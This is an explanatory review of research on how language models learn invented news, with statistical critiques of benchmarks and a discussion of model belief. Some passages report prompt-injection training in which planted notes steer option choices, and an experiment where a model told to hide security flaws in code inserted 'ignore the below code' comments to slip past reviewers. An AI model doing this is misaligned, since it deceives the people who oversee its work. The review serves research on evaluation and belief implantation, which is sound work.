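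Larger models write better questions and may also learn better from them. To separate these effects, Park and colleagues trained each of the six models on questions written by each of the six, and averaged accuracy in mathematics and coding. Results were good only when the learner was capable enough and the questions were good enough. Past those thresholds, a strong model trained on a weaker model's questions could outperform the weaker model.

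Larger models also seemed to need fewer training conversations. In mathematics, models with at least 3 billion parameters reached similar accuracy when trained with the same amount of computation. A 14-billion-parameter model uses nearly five times as much computation per conversation as a 3-billion-parameter one, so it reached that accuracy with about a fifth of the conversations. The two smallest models remained less accurate even with as much computation as the 14-billion-parameter model used. Park and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

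### Why showing the report first prevents learning

Park and colleagues also tried leaving the report in the training conversations, so that the model first gave the report and then answered a question about it. The model then learned almost nothing from the answers, with every kind of self-generated material and at every model size. They call this effect *contextual shadowing*.

The explanation lies in how training works. A model adjusts its weights in proportion to how badly it predicted the next token. If it gives the right token a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, and the push to raise that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. Take "Patel" as a single token and suppose that the model gives it a probability of 1% without the report and 99% with it:

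| | Probability of "Patel" | Loss | Push to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report absent | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Report shown first | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When the report is in the prompt, the model already predicts the answer by reading it, so training has almost nothing to correct. The small adjustment that training does make mostly improves the model's reading, which doesn't help once the report is removed. Park and colleagues did not measure these adjustments directly, but their interpretation fits their results well.

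A model can still learn when text comes before the answer. Yu and Ji trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to write out the relevant news before answering a question. They used 50 CNN articles from March and April 2023 and tested the model on 301 questions written by GPT-4. The method raised a factual consistency score, which runs from 0 to 1, by up to 0.16 across this dataset and another based on Wikipedia.

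Here the news comes after the question, so the model has to learn which news is relevant to a question. At test time, it can write out that news and read its own text. In the format that Park and colleagues tested, the news came before the question, and nothing in the test prompted the model to recite it.

Li and Goyal found another prefix that helps. They put text that the model had written about the same subject from its old knowledge before each training article, and trained the model to predict the article but not the prefix. An old description of Zendaya doesn't include the news that fashion brands have dropped her, so the model still has to learn it from the article. At test time, the model again writes what it remembers about the subject before it answers.

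Training can also make models worse at answering with the report in the prompt. Park and colleagues found that this sometimes happened as models got better at answering from memory. They call this the "curse of overexposure" and saw it in most training runs, though longer training often reversed it. They suspect that training damages the mechanism models use to read from context, but say their experiments cannot identify the cause.

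### How the scoring affects the comparison

Answer format may be part of the cause. Models are supposed to give their reasoning and then a line that begins "Answer:", and the scoring program searches for that word. Park and colleagues published 15 replies from models trained on reports, paraphrases or implications, and seven lack this line, while all five published replies from Self-QA models include it. In one of the seven, the smallest model, trained on paraphrases, replied, "The most appropriate answer is A: Glowing flowers called Luminiflora." This is correct, but a program that strictly followed the published rule would miss it.

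Self-QA trains a model to write out its reasoning and then a final answer, much as the test requires, while plain fine-tuning trains it to recite news. Some of Self-QA's advantage may come from this practice with the test's format. Park and colleagues also report that accuracy after plain fine-tuning almost always drops to zero by the end of training. A model that had only failed to learn the news should still guess correctly sometimes, so many of these models had probably stopped giving readable answers. Reporting the share of unreadable answers would show whether they had.

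The order of the options is less of a concern because Park and colleagues shuffled them for each of the five attempts at a question. A model that always chose A would therefore score about 25% on average. Five shuffles cannot balance the positions exactly for any one question, and the correct answer never lands in position A about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), but these differences mostly cancel out over 75 questions.

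Park and colleagues compared 11 *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, and chose the best one using the same questions that provide the reported score. This biases the score upward because it favours checkpoints that did well by chance.

By a rough calculation, luck could add about 4 percentage points to the reported accuracy. Suppose that a model's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout training, with an even chance on every question. With 75 questions asked five times each, the random error of one measurement is √(0.25/375), or 2.6 percentage points. The highest of 11 such measurements will on average be 1.59 times this error above the true value, so the reported accuracy would be about 54%. Luck adds less if the model answers most questions the same way every time. Real ups and downs in accuracy during training add to the bias.

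This selection doesn't change the ranking of the methods. Plain fine-tuning gains most from it, because its accuracy collapses later, and still performs worse. Park and colleagues also found the same overall pattern at two fixed points, after one and four passes through the data. However, in-context accuracy before training is measured only once and gets no such advantage, so the selection makes the gap between training and in-context reading look smaller than it is. Researchers could avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint with a separate set of questions.

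Overlap between training and test questions may also inflate the Self-QA results. One mathematics item defines the "fs-sum" of *x* and *y* as *x*² + *y*, and a test question asks for the fs-sum of 5 and 3. There are only 100 such questions with whole numbers from 1 to 10, so a model that writes hundreds of questions about this item could easily write that one. It might then remember the answer, 28, without being able to calculate the fs-sum of 6 and 2. Even without an exact match, Self-QA gives a model practice on similar questions, which the other methods do not. This practice is a benefit if the aim is to teach the news, but it makes the test less demanding. Park and colleagues do not report how often the questions overlapped. The simplest check would be to remove close matches from the training data and retrain.

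A gain in accuracy after training does not necessarily come from learning the facts, since training on invented events can also improve accuracy on events the model never saw.

### What 75 questions can show

Each subject in New News has 75 questions, so a small difference in accuracy is weak evidence that one method is better than another. If the questions are independent, the *standard error* of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions, which is its typical error from the choice of questions, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy on 75 questions, this is 5.8 percentage points.

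But the questions are not independent, because five of them concern each report. A model that has not learned that Patel broke the record will probably miss several of the five. The *design effect* measures how much this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of questions per report and *ρ* is the correlation between answers about the same report. If *ρ* is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 75 questions then give as much information as 25 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 5.8 to 5.8 × √3, or about 10 points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 30% to 70%. The 0.5 is an assumption, but anyone with the individual answers could calculate the real value.

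Asking each question five times gives 375 answers per subject, but this reduces only the randomness in how a model answers, and the test still covers the same 15 reports. Combining all five subjects helps more. With 375 different questions and the same correlation, the standard error is about 4.5 points.

Comparisons between methods are more precise than these figures suggest, because every method is tested on the same questions. A report that is hard to learn lowers all the scores, so the difference between two methods changes less. Researchers should therefore calculate the difference for each of the 15 reports and see how consistent it is. The advantage of Self-QA appears across subjects and model sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence would be much weaker for a claim that Self-QA works a few points better in coding than in mathematics.

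### Recalling an update and reasoning from it

New News uses fairly direct questions about the news. Li and Goyal also tested whether models apply an update when the question does not mention the update's subject. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on their invented articles mixed with real ones, as ordinary text rather than conversations.

The direct test had 1,000 questions, one for each update. In each, the model had to choose the current fact from four options: the update, the old fact and two other wrong statements. The table shows how often each model chose the new and the old fact. The models in the first four rows wrote out their reasoning before answering.

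| | Llama: new / old | Mistral: new / old |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.3% / 87.6% | 2.7% / 91.8% |
| Trained on the articles | 17.3% / 67.2% | 4.2% / 88.3% |
| Trained on the articles and rewritten versions | 19.7% / 66.1% | 40.4% / 41.4% |
| Trained with old knowledge as a prefix | 45.1% / 45.4% | 34.5% / 57.8% |
| Passages from the articles in the prompt | 82.2% / 15.9% | 74.5% / 20.8% |

Both models did much better with the news in the prompt than after any of these kinds of training. Every trained model still chose the old fact more often than the new one. Part of the reason may be the amount of training. These models were trained once on each of five invented articles per update, not counting any rewritten versions, while Park and colleagues used 1,024 conversations per report and repeated them four times.

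The models trained with prefixes scored 60.7% and 71.0% when the old answer was not among the options. They had evidently stored something about many updates that they did not use when the old answer was available. A test that left out the old answers would have made the training look far more successful.

Models sometimes answered correctly without remembering the articles accurately. Li and Goyal read 100 written recollections that had led to right answers and found that a quarter only copied or reworded the options. Of the concrete details that models recalled, 58% matched the articles. Models remembered causes and effects better than names and numbers. With prefix training, Llama correctly answered 65.9% of open questions about what triggered an update or what it led to, but 52.5% of those about details.

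For the indirect test, the researchers wrote 60 questions by hand about updates that both models had identified correctly in the multiple-choice test. In one update, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship, and the question is which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors. A trained model listed the festival first, even though the update implies that the firm no longer sponsors it.

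Before this test, the models had also trained on about 4,200 direct questions and answers about the updates, but this made little difference. Depending on the model and training method, 78% to 85% of responses contained the old fact, and only 0.3% to 3.0% contained the new one.

The second figure makes the models look worse than they are. A model that has learned about the festival can correctly leave it out of a list of events that the firm still sponsors, but Li and Goyal count such responses as containing neither fact. These made up another 15% to 22%. Some of those models may have applied the update, while others may have omitted the festival for unrelated reasons. The share of old answers is therefore the better measure of failure, and it is still very high.

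Putting the news in the prompt was also only a partial solution. When the researchers supplied exactly the right passages, 69.6% of responses contained the new fact and 25.5% the old one. When a search system had to find the passages, these figures were 16.8% and 66.2%. The system had little information to search with, because a question about Baillie Gifford does not mention the festival.

The contrast with New News probably comes partly from the questions. A New News question about Python 3.19 names the version, and one of the options describes the new feature. These cues help a model trained on the report retrieve it. Such a model may answer almost as accurately as one given the report in its prompt, yet still not use the feature when simply asked to write a program.

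All the models in both studies date from 2024, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Accuracy after Self-QA rose with model size, so current models may well learn more from the same training. It is less clear whether they would also apply what they learned to indirect questions, because Li and Goyal tested only two models of similar size. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5, another 2024 model, attributes the uneven results of teaching facts this way to specific features of the training, and rejects the view that fine-tuning is suited only to styles and tasks. If that is right, repeating the New News experiments on a current model would require varying the number and kind of training texts as well as the model.

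## Answer patterns learned without the facts

To see what training on invented documents teaches a model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues divided FictionalQA by event. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the documents about two-thirds of the events and kept the others as *held-out events*. GPT-4o invented both groups in the same way, but the training data contained no documents about the held-out events. If training taught the model only facts, its accuracy should have risen on the first group and stayed the same on the second. It rose by almost the same amount on both:

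| | Questions | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained events | 1,984 | 31.91% | 45.31% | 13.4 points |
| Held-out events | 1,052 | 30.51% | 43.44% | 12.9 points |

Before training, the model ranked the option "tie" first on a held-out question about who discovered the Waterfall Whisper phenomenon. After training, it correctly chose Thomas Bright, although it had still read nothing about him or the phenomenon.

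The fictional documents seem to have caused the improvement, since accuracy stayed flat when the researchers trained a model on ordinary web text alone. However, they used Llama 3.2 1B for this control, and smaller models also gained less from the fictional documents. A control with the 8-billion-parameter model would have been more convincing.

### How much the facts contributed

The gain was 0.48 percentage points larger on the trained events. To see whether this could be luck, count the answers that changed. On the trained events, 357 answers went from wrong to right and 91 from right to wrong. On the held-out events, the numbers were 183 and 47. If each question counts as +1, −1 or 0, the variance of the change is the share of answers that changed minus the square of the gain:

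- trained events: (357 + 91)/1,984 − 0.134² = 0.208
- held-out events: (183 + 47)/1,052 − 0.129² = 0.202

The standard error of the difference between the gains is then √(0.208/1,984 + 0.202/1,052), or 1.7 percentage points. That error is more than three times the difference, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.9 to 3.9 points.

The true uncertainty is larger, because this calculation treats the questions as independent. FictionalQA has about 30 questions per event. Even a correlation of 0.1 between changes on the same event would give a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9 and double the standard error to 3.4 points.

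The experiment therefore does not separate learning the facts from learning the style. Someone who tested only the trained events would have seen a 13.4-point gain and might have attributed all of it to new knowledge.

The model may still have learned some facts that the test did not reveal. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) shows that a model can learn a fact without being able to retrieve it. It compares two models trained on the same statements. One had already practised retrieving other facts through five forms of request, while the other had seen only statements. Both could complete the new statements more than 99% of the time, but when the request took the form of a list, the model that had seen only statements failed on nearly all the same facts. The FictionalQA models were trained on documents and never on questions, so they may have stored facts that they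 could not use in a multiple-choice test.

Another FictionalQA experiment gives weak evidence that learning facts helped raise accuracy. The researchers compared training on all 15 documents about two-thirds of the events with training on ten of the 15 documents about every event. Both sets contain about 1,000 documents, but accuracy rose more with the set that covered every event. The model may have learned facts about more events, or the wider range of stories may have taught it the general patterns better.

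### What the model may have learned instead

Kirchenbauer and colleagues call learning individual facts *atomic* and learning general features of the texts *distributional*. They conclude that their models' learning was mostly distributional, and they looked for the features responsible.

Of the questions the model initially got wrong, it later answered 26.4% correctly on trained events and 25.0% on held-out events. It kept about 85% of its initially right answers in both groups. More than a quarter of the newly right answers came on questions where the model had first chosen the misplaced option "Western and Eastern" and then dropped it. Without these cases, it corrected 21.0% of its wrong answers on trained events and 19.1% on held-out events, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

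On held-out events, the model learned 32.0% of the questions whose answers appear word for word in the source document, but only 12.1% of the others. On trained events, the figures were 34.6% and 12.4%. Memory could explain the difference only for trained events, because the model had never read the documents about the held-out ones. Answers that appear word for word may be easier to recognize, perhaps because more of them are short names.

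The researchers also checked whether the newly answered questions in the two groups came from documents with similar vocabulary. These documents shared 35% of their words, while other pairs of groups shared up to 39%, so similar vocabulary did not explain the transfer. Neither did shared names or the words in the answers. The test is crude because overlap also depends on the size of the groups. The lowest values all involve the 47 held-out questions that the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, by far the smallest group.

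These checks do not identify the pattern the model learned. A general preference for GPT-4o's style probably does not explain the gain, because GPT-4o wrote all four options, each as an answer to some question. The model must have become better at matching answers to questions. It may have learned that "who discovered" calls for a person's full name, or become better at predicting which detail GPT-4o would put in a story. Researchers could test the first explanation by giving every "who" question four full names as options. If accuracy on the held-out events still rose, the model must be using something more specific than the type of answer.

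Even small models can learn these patterns. Chandak and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a model with roughly 500 million parameters, to choose answers from the options alone. On new questions from TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag, it did about as well as a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It failed to learn from benchmarks with ten options.

### Answering when a fact is missing

When the news is in the prompt, NeoQA's questions with missing evidence are more useful than held-out events, which help little because the model has not trained on any of the events. For these questions, Glockner and colleagues gave the model every article up to the question's date except those containing one of the necessary facts, so the correct choice became "unanswerable".

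In the question about Selvia Renek's doubts, for example, the missing fact might be the link between her and the investigative piece. When such a link was missing, models often assumed it and gave the original answer anyway. That answer made up 69.7% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors and 90.7% of Qwen2.5 14B's. The other five open models fell in between.

This casts doubt on their right answers when the evidence was complete, since a model that always assumes the link will also get those questions right. Most models tended to answer a question correctly with full evidence but fail to decline it once the link was removed. The *phi coefficient*, a correlation between two yes-or-no results, was about −0.37 for the two largest Qwen2.5 models. But excessive caution would also produce a negative correlation, because a model that declines too readily gets the full-evidence version wrong and the version without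 the link right.

A high score on answerable questions can wrongly suggest that a model combined facts from different articles. GPT-4 Turbo answered 88% of the answerable multi-hop questions correctly, but when some of the evidence was missing, it correctly declined only 25.3% of the time. The 25.3% figure comes from roughly 100 questions, so its standard error is about four percentage points, far too small to change this conclusion.

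The amount of other text in the prompt also affects how often a model declines to answer. In a smaller set of questions with no irrelevant articles, Qwen2.5 14B declined 84% of the time when evidence for a multi-hop question was missing. In the main experiment, with dozens of other articles in the prompt, it declined 45% of the time. Missing evidence is probably harder to notice when the model has more to read.

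It is arguably sometimes reasonable to assume the link. If Renek is the only critic in the remaining articles, a reader may well guess that she wrote the investigative piece. A helpful assistant might offer that guess and say it is uncertain. NeoQA has no answer option for a guess marked as uncertain, so its score measures whether a model sticks to what the articles establish.

Newer models are better at finding the evidence. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) gave several models 402 NeoQA questions with 18 articles each, two of which contained the answer. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 8B did about as well with all 18 articles as with only those two. It also did well when instructions pointed it to the wrong articles. But all these questions had complete evidence, so the experiment does not show whether the model would decline to answer when a fact is missing.

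### A score that rewards declining

A test with unanswerable questions needs a score that a model cannot raise by always declining to answer. Of the 5,959 questions in NeoQA's main experiment, 4,802 are unanswerable, so a model that always declined would be right 81% of the time without reading anything.

Glockner and colleagues therefore use the *ADTScore* (Answer Deflection Tradeoff Score). It is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions, *a*, and accuracy on unanswerable questions, *u*:

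ADTScore = 2*au* / (*a* + *u*)

Qwen2.5 32B answered about 73.8% of the answerable questions correctly and declined about 41.5% of the unanswerable ones. Its ADTScore is the harmonic mean of these results, 2 × 73.8 × 41.5 / (73.8 + 41.5), or about 53. This is lower than the ordinary average of 58 because the harmonic mean stays closer to the weaker result. If either result is zero, the ADTScore is zero, so a model that always declines gets no credit.

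The smallest model, Phi3 mini, scored 12.9, below the 14.3 expected from random guessing. It answered 80% of the answerable multi-hop questions correctly but almost never declined to answer when it should have. GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.4 on a smaller sample, below Qwen2.5 32B's score, although it did better on the answerable questions.

The ADTScore still combines different abilities. More than half of the unanswerable questions have complete evidence but contain an altered detail, such as a wrong surname. A model could improve its ADTScore by spotting more of these details while still assuming that every missing link holds. Researchers have to look at the questions with a missing link separately to find out whether a model takes this shortcut.

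### Choosing whatever is surprising

Park and colleagues trained each model on all 15 New News reports in a subject and tested it on questions about the same 15, so no reports were held out. In most of the questions, the answer a model would expect from its prior knowledge is one of the wrong options.

A model could therefore learn a rule for choosing answers instead of the facts in the reports. In the leaderboards subject, Andres Patel displaces Usain Bolt, a newly discovered bird called the Feathered Goliath becomes the tallest on Earth, and an object called Renovatio Proxima is found to be closer to us than Proxima Centauri. A model trained on many such reports might learn to choose the unfamiliar name or, in the other subjects, the most surprising option. Every report in the training data could strengthen such a rule, but only one in 15 is about Patel.

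A model could answer the Patel question correctly every time by choosing the unfamiliar name. A model that learned only to avoid the answer it would have given before would also do better, since a random guess among the three remaining options is right 33% of the time.

This is only a hypothesis about New News, and some of the results count against it. Plain fine-tuning and training on paraphrases used the same surprising reports but helped much less than Self-QA. Self-QA also worked best in mathematics and coding. A model could not work out that the addiplication of 3 and 4 is 28 just by preferring surprising answers. Such a preference is a more serious concern for leaderboards, discoveries and events, where the gains were smaller.

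A similar shortcut did appear in a different kind of training. *Zuse* (2026) describes a family of models that choose among given options in European languages. The developer wanted them to ignore instructions planted in a document, such as a note telling the model to pick a particular option. Training with such notes seemed to work well on a 4-billion-parameter model, reducing the share of planted instructions it followed from 37.6% to 0.2%.

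But the model was more accurate on documents with planted notes (81.7%) than on clean documents (75.6%), even though an attack should not raise accuracy. Every note in the training data had named a wrong option, so the model could learn to rule out whichever option the note named. After the developer changed some notes to name the right option, accuracy with the notes fell to 71.9%, compared with 75.5% without them. Each result comes from a single training run, and the runs also differed in another respect, so the exact effect is uncertain. Still, the rise in accuracy under attack is hard to explain without some such shortcut.

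Training on many false reports can also teach a model to go along with reports in general. Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about many different false facts, with the relevant fact stated in the prompt each time. The trained model went along with false facts in its prompt more readily than the original did. If a benchmark of invented news trained a model this way, the model's in-context score might improve on every report, including ones it had never seen.

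### Controls for these shortcuts

No single control detects all of these shortcuts:

| Control | Shortcut it can detect | Sign that the model uses the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out events | Patterns shared by all the invented reports | Accuracy rises as much on events left out of training |
| Two versions of a report with different keys | A fixed preference for one option | The answer stays the same when the report changes |
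| Removed evidence | Answering from only part of the news | The model gives the original answer instead of declining |
| Questions whose unsurprising answer is right | Choosing whatever is new or unexpected | The model rejects an old answer that still holds |

Held-out events would be easy to add to New News. Researchers could train on ten of the 15 reports in a subject and test on all 15. They could do this three times, leaving out a different five each time, so that each report is trained on twice and held out once. Subtracting the average gain on held-out reports from the gain on trained reports would estimate how much the model learned from the reports themselves.

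New News already includes some questions, such as the one about the Concorde, where the unsurprising answer is correct. Reporting scores on these questions separately would show whether training makes models worse at them.

### Two versions of the Patel report

To apply the two-version control to the Patel report, researchers could write a copy that credits the run of 9.50 s to another invented sprinter, Tomas Reiter. Both versions would use the same question with the options Usain Bolt, Carl Lewis, Andres Patel and Tomas Reiter. A model earns credit only if it answers correctly with both versions:

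| How the model chooses | Answer with the Patel version | Answer with the Reiter version | Chance of getting both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the report | Patel | Reiter | 100% |
| Uses prior knowledge | Bolt | Bolt | 0% |
| Always prefers Patel | Patel | Patel | 0% |
| Picks one of the unfamiliar names at random | Patel half the time | Reiter half the time | 25% |

The last two models would each average 50% accuracy, twice the chance level, although neither uses the report. Requiring both answers to be right lowers their scores to 0% and 25%. A model that guesses among all four options would get both right 6% of the time.

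A model could still pass by picking the name next to the word "fastest". A third version would detect this: "Andres Patel just ran 100 m in 9.60 s, the fastest time by any man since 2009." The right answer is now Bolt, whose record of 9.58 s still stands. A model that matches words or prefers surprising answers would choose Patel. But a model could also get the right answer by ignoring the news, so this version is informative only alongside the original.

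The fine-tuned condition requires two copies of the model, because training one copy on both versions of a report would teach it contradictory facts. Two training runs could cover the whole benchmark if researchers randomly assigned one version of each report to the first copy and the other version to the second.

Suppose the copy trained on the Patel version chooses Patel 60% of the time, while the copy trained on the Reiter version chooses Patel 25% of the time. The 35-percentage-point difference comes from what the reports say about the race. The 25% is how often a model chooses Patel for other reasons. A benchmark with only the original report would give only the 60% figure, so its users couldn't separate the two causes.

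The same method works for items without names. If a second version defines addiplication as (*x* + *y*) · *x*, the addiplication of 3 and 4 changes from 28 to 21. A model that has learned only to add and then multiply would have no basis for choosing between the two answers.

### Paired reports in recent studies

Language models can produce such pairs quickly. *COFFEQA* (2026) includes a prompt for rewriting a passage to support a different answer while leaving everything else unchanged. For the Patel report, this means replacing one name. Longer articles need more care, because details such as a runner's nationality or earlier races may also have to change.

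Several recent studies compare models' accuracy on true and false versions of a text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) hid two facts in a long text and asked questions that required both. The second fact either agreed with common knowledge or contradicted it, for example by stating that black coffee has milk. Accuracy on the contradictory version was about 17 percentage points lower for GPT-OSS-120B, 16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only Gemini 3 Flash did not lose accuracy. The other models evidently used prior knowledge to help answer some of the ordinary questions.

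*Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) reports a similar effect in longer answers. The researchers took 20 sentences from Wikipedia on each of 20 topics and made false versions by swapping people and places. All six models tested drew less on the supplied text when all its sentences were false than when all were true.

These pairs also differ in plausibility, so they measure how strongly a model relies on prior knowledge over the text. Two invented reports can be equally plausible. Patel and Reiter are equally unknown, and their times are identical, so a change in the model's answer has to come from the name in the report.

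Researchers can also mix several kinds of question. *When Less is More* (2026) tests whether models keep the content of a text when they compress it. Its instructions require 12 questions about each text. Three are unanswerable, and at least five of the other nine must have answers that conflict with what an educated reader would expect, while the rest can have unsurprising answers. With this mixture, a model could not earn a high score by always choosing the surprising answer or by always declining to answer.

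Models can also learn to pass a control if it appears in their training data. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained models to judge whether a text supports a scientific claim, refutes it or contains too little information. In one experiment, all the training examples of "too little information" had a placeholder instead of a text. The model learned to recognize the placeholder perfectly, but it failed on all 54 test cases in which a real text was related to the claim but did not settle it. It usually answered that the text supported the claim.

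Training on unrelated texts raised the success rate on these cases to only 22%, compared with 69% for training on related but insufficient texts. NeoQA uses the harder kind of case, because other articles about the same events usually remain after the researchers remove a fact. A model trained on NeoQA might still learn other signs that a question is unanswerable, and Glockner and colleagues advise against using the dataset for training.

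## Whether a right answer shows belief

A model that names Patel after reading the Patel version of the report, and Reiter after reading the Reiter version, is using the news. Someone might go further and argue that it believes the news:

1. The model's answer depends on the news.
2. The model chose the answer that would be right if the news were true.
3. So the model believes the news.

Paired reports can establish the first premise, and the score establishes the second. But the conclusion that the model believes the news also depends on a false premise, that a model gives such an answer only when it takes the news to be true.

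### Using the news without believing it

A model can choose Patel for several reasons other than belief:

- It can answer according to the report. The in-context prompt in New News begins "Given this news:", so a model may take the question to mean "Who is the fastest man according to this news?"
- It can play along, treating the report as the start of a story and answering as someone in the story would.
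- It can follow the report as an instruction. Developers often put statements in a prompt because they want the model to act on them, and a helpful model may do so whatever it takes to be true.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to pretend that a false account of the world was true. The model scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered the true and false versions, but it did poorly when they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, it gave the false answer much less often than models trained on the same kinds of false facts. Its multiple-choice score alone would not have shown that it was pretending.

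Even a model trained on the news, rather than shown it in the prompt, may act as though it is true without believing it. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers trained Qwen3-32B on documents stating that a claim is false but that "Qwen3" believes it. The model then acted to a moderate extent as though the claim were true, but much less so when this would have harmed the user. It may have been acting out the documents' description of it. It may instead have come to believe the claim even though the documents called it false, but then the harm to the user should have made less difference.

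A model's written reasoning can also conflict with its answer. Sutradhar and Roger collected responses in which a model's reasoning did not shift towards an answer suggested in its prompt. In many of these, the model reasoned correctly but switched to the suggested answer at the end, without mentioning the suggestion. A multiple-choice test would count each of these responses as accepting the suggestion.

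### Standards for ascribing belief

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2021) start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that even a thermostat has beliefs, if a belief is just a state that carries information. They mainly test logical consistency. A model that believes the Patel report should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and should accept what follows from the report, such as that Bolt no longer holds the record. They found that the models of the time had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

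Consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a model that plays along well is also consistent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore consider what happens inside the model. They propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it generally tracks the truth on subjects the model knows about.
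- **Coherence:** it respects logic. If it marks "Patel holds the record" as true, it should mark "Patel does not hold the record" as false.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects, from sprinting to geography.
- **Use:** the model's behaviour depends on it.

The accuracy condition applies to the representation as a whole, so a model can still have false beliefs. A model would falsely believe the Patel report if the representation that usually tracks the truth marked the report as true, and the model acted on it.

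One reply is that reliable behaviour is enough for some purposes. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) loosely defines belief in a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. The paper adds that it is still uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense.

In one of their experiments, they trained a model on the false claim that human reviewers skip any code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide security flaws in code. The model sometimes added these comments, which would help someone find the flaws. Yet when it saw the true and false accounts side by side, it nearly always recognized the claim as false. The claim still worked as a trap because the model used it, whether or not the model believed it.

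The reply is also right about a chatbot that answers questions from today's newspapers. Its users need it to report the articles accurately, and firm belief could be a drawback if a newspaper corrects its story tomorrow. But reliable answers to direct questions are not enough to show that a model has updated its picture of the world. Such a model should also use the news when nobody mentions it, for example when writing about Bolt's career.

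### Training on synthetic documents

Wang and colleagues wanted to change what a model treats as true, so they needed a stronger method than stating a fact in the prompt. In *synthetic document finetuning*, researchers train a model on machine-written documents that are written as if a false claim were true. The researchers write a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model breaks this description into key facts, lists the kinds of document that might mention each one, develops ideas for specific documents, and writes and revises them. The researchers then train the model on these documents as though they were ordinary web text.

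Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 documents per claim, compared with 15 per event in FictionalQA. They also used four tests of belief, which would look like this for the Patel report:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Knowledge question | Choose Patel from four options, which need not include Bolt |
| Choice between versions | Choose between Patel and Bolt |
| Open question | Say in its own words who holds the record |
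| Comparison of accounts | Read full accounts of both versions and decide which is more likely to be true |

The trained models accepted most of the false claims, but when they compared a true account with a false one, they chose the false one less often as the claims became less plausible. One Claude model was trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but recognized the law as false when it compared the two accounts. A test that only required the model to apply the law would have suggested that the model believed it.

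The untrained models' results also show why a right answer may be weak evidence of belief. These models scored above 25% on the knowledge questions because they could sometimes guess the answer from the wording. For events after their training data ended, they sometimes preferred the false version. In one such pair, the true account is that a Jeju Air plane crashed in South Korea in December 2024, and the false one is that it landed safely. A model with no information about the flight will naturally rate a safe landing as more likely. With invented news, a model can likewise choose the right answer without believing the story whenever that answer is the more ordinary outcome.

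### Generality, robustness and internal representation

Slocum and colleagues developed these tests into a measure of *belief depth*, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B and compared three methods: training on synthetic documents; a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 written by a Claude model; and AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly to replace one stated fact with another.

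*Generality* means that the model applies the claim to related problems. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Models with the claims in the prompt and models trained on documents both applied them widely, except when the claims were blatantly false, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly failed to apply them.

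With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, training on many kinds of document instead of paraphrases of one description had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. A benchmark with only direct questions would have missed most of this improvement.

*Robustness* means that the model maintains the claim when it is challenged. To test this, the researchers told models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. One false claim was that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections. When told to use common sense, the model with the claim in its prompt correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, while the model trained on the claim still answered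 that it had passed.

Under pressure, models often abandoned claims given in the prompt but kept most claims they had learned from documents, apart from the blatantly false ones. When the researchers made a trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, it changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Detailed evidence had more effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the trained models gave up their false claims much more often. But the untrained model was about as easily persuaded by search results that supported a false claim it had previously rejected. So changing an answer in response to evidence doesn't show that the model never believed the original answer. A person who believed the Patel report should also reconsider after seeing an official list of records that doesn't include him.

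To test *internal representation*, Slocum and colleagues used *probes*, simple classifiers trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes as it reads them. A probe trained on general knowledge usually classified the implanted claims as true, whether the model had learned them from documents or only read them in its prompt. The probe results therefore did not show the difference that appeared under pressure.

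A stricter probe had a better chance of detecting it. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Invented news is most like the claims the probe missed, so training on enough documents might make a model represent the Patel report much as it represents real knowledge.

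Even when a probe detects a false claim, the model may still believe it. Synthetic documents contain unusually many words that express surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that their probe partly relied on traces of these words.

### Trying to make a model believe its prompt

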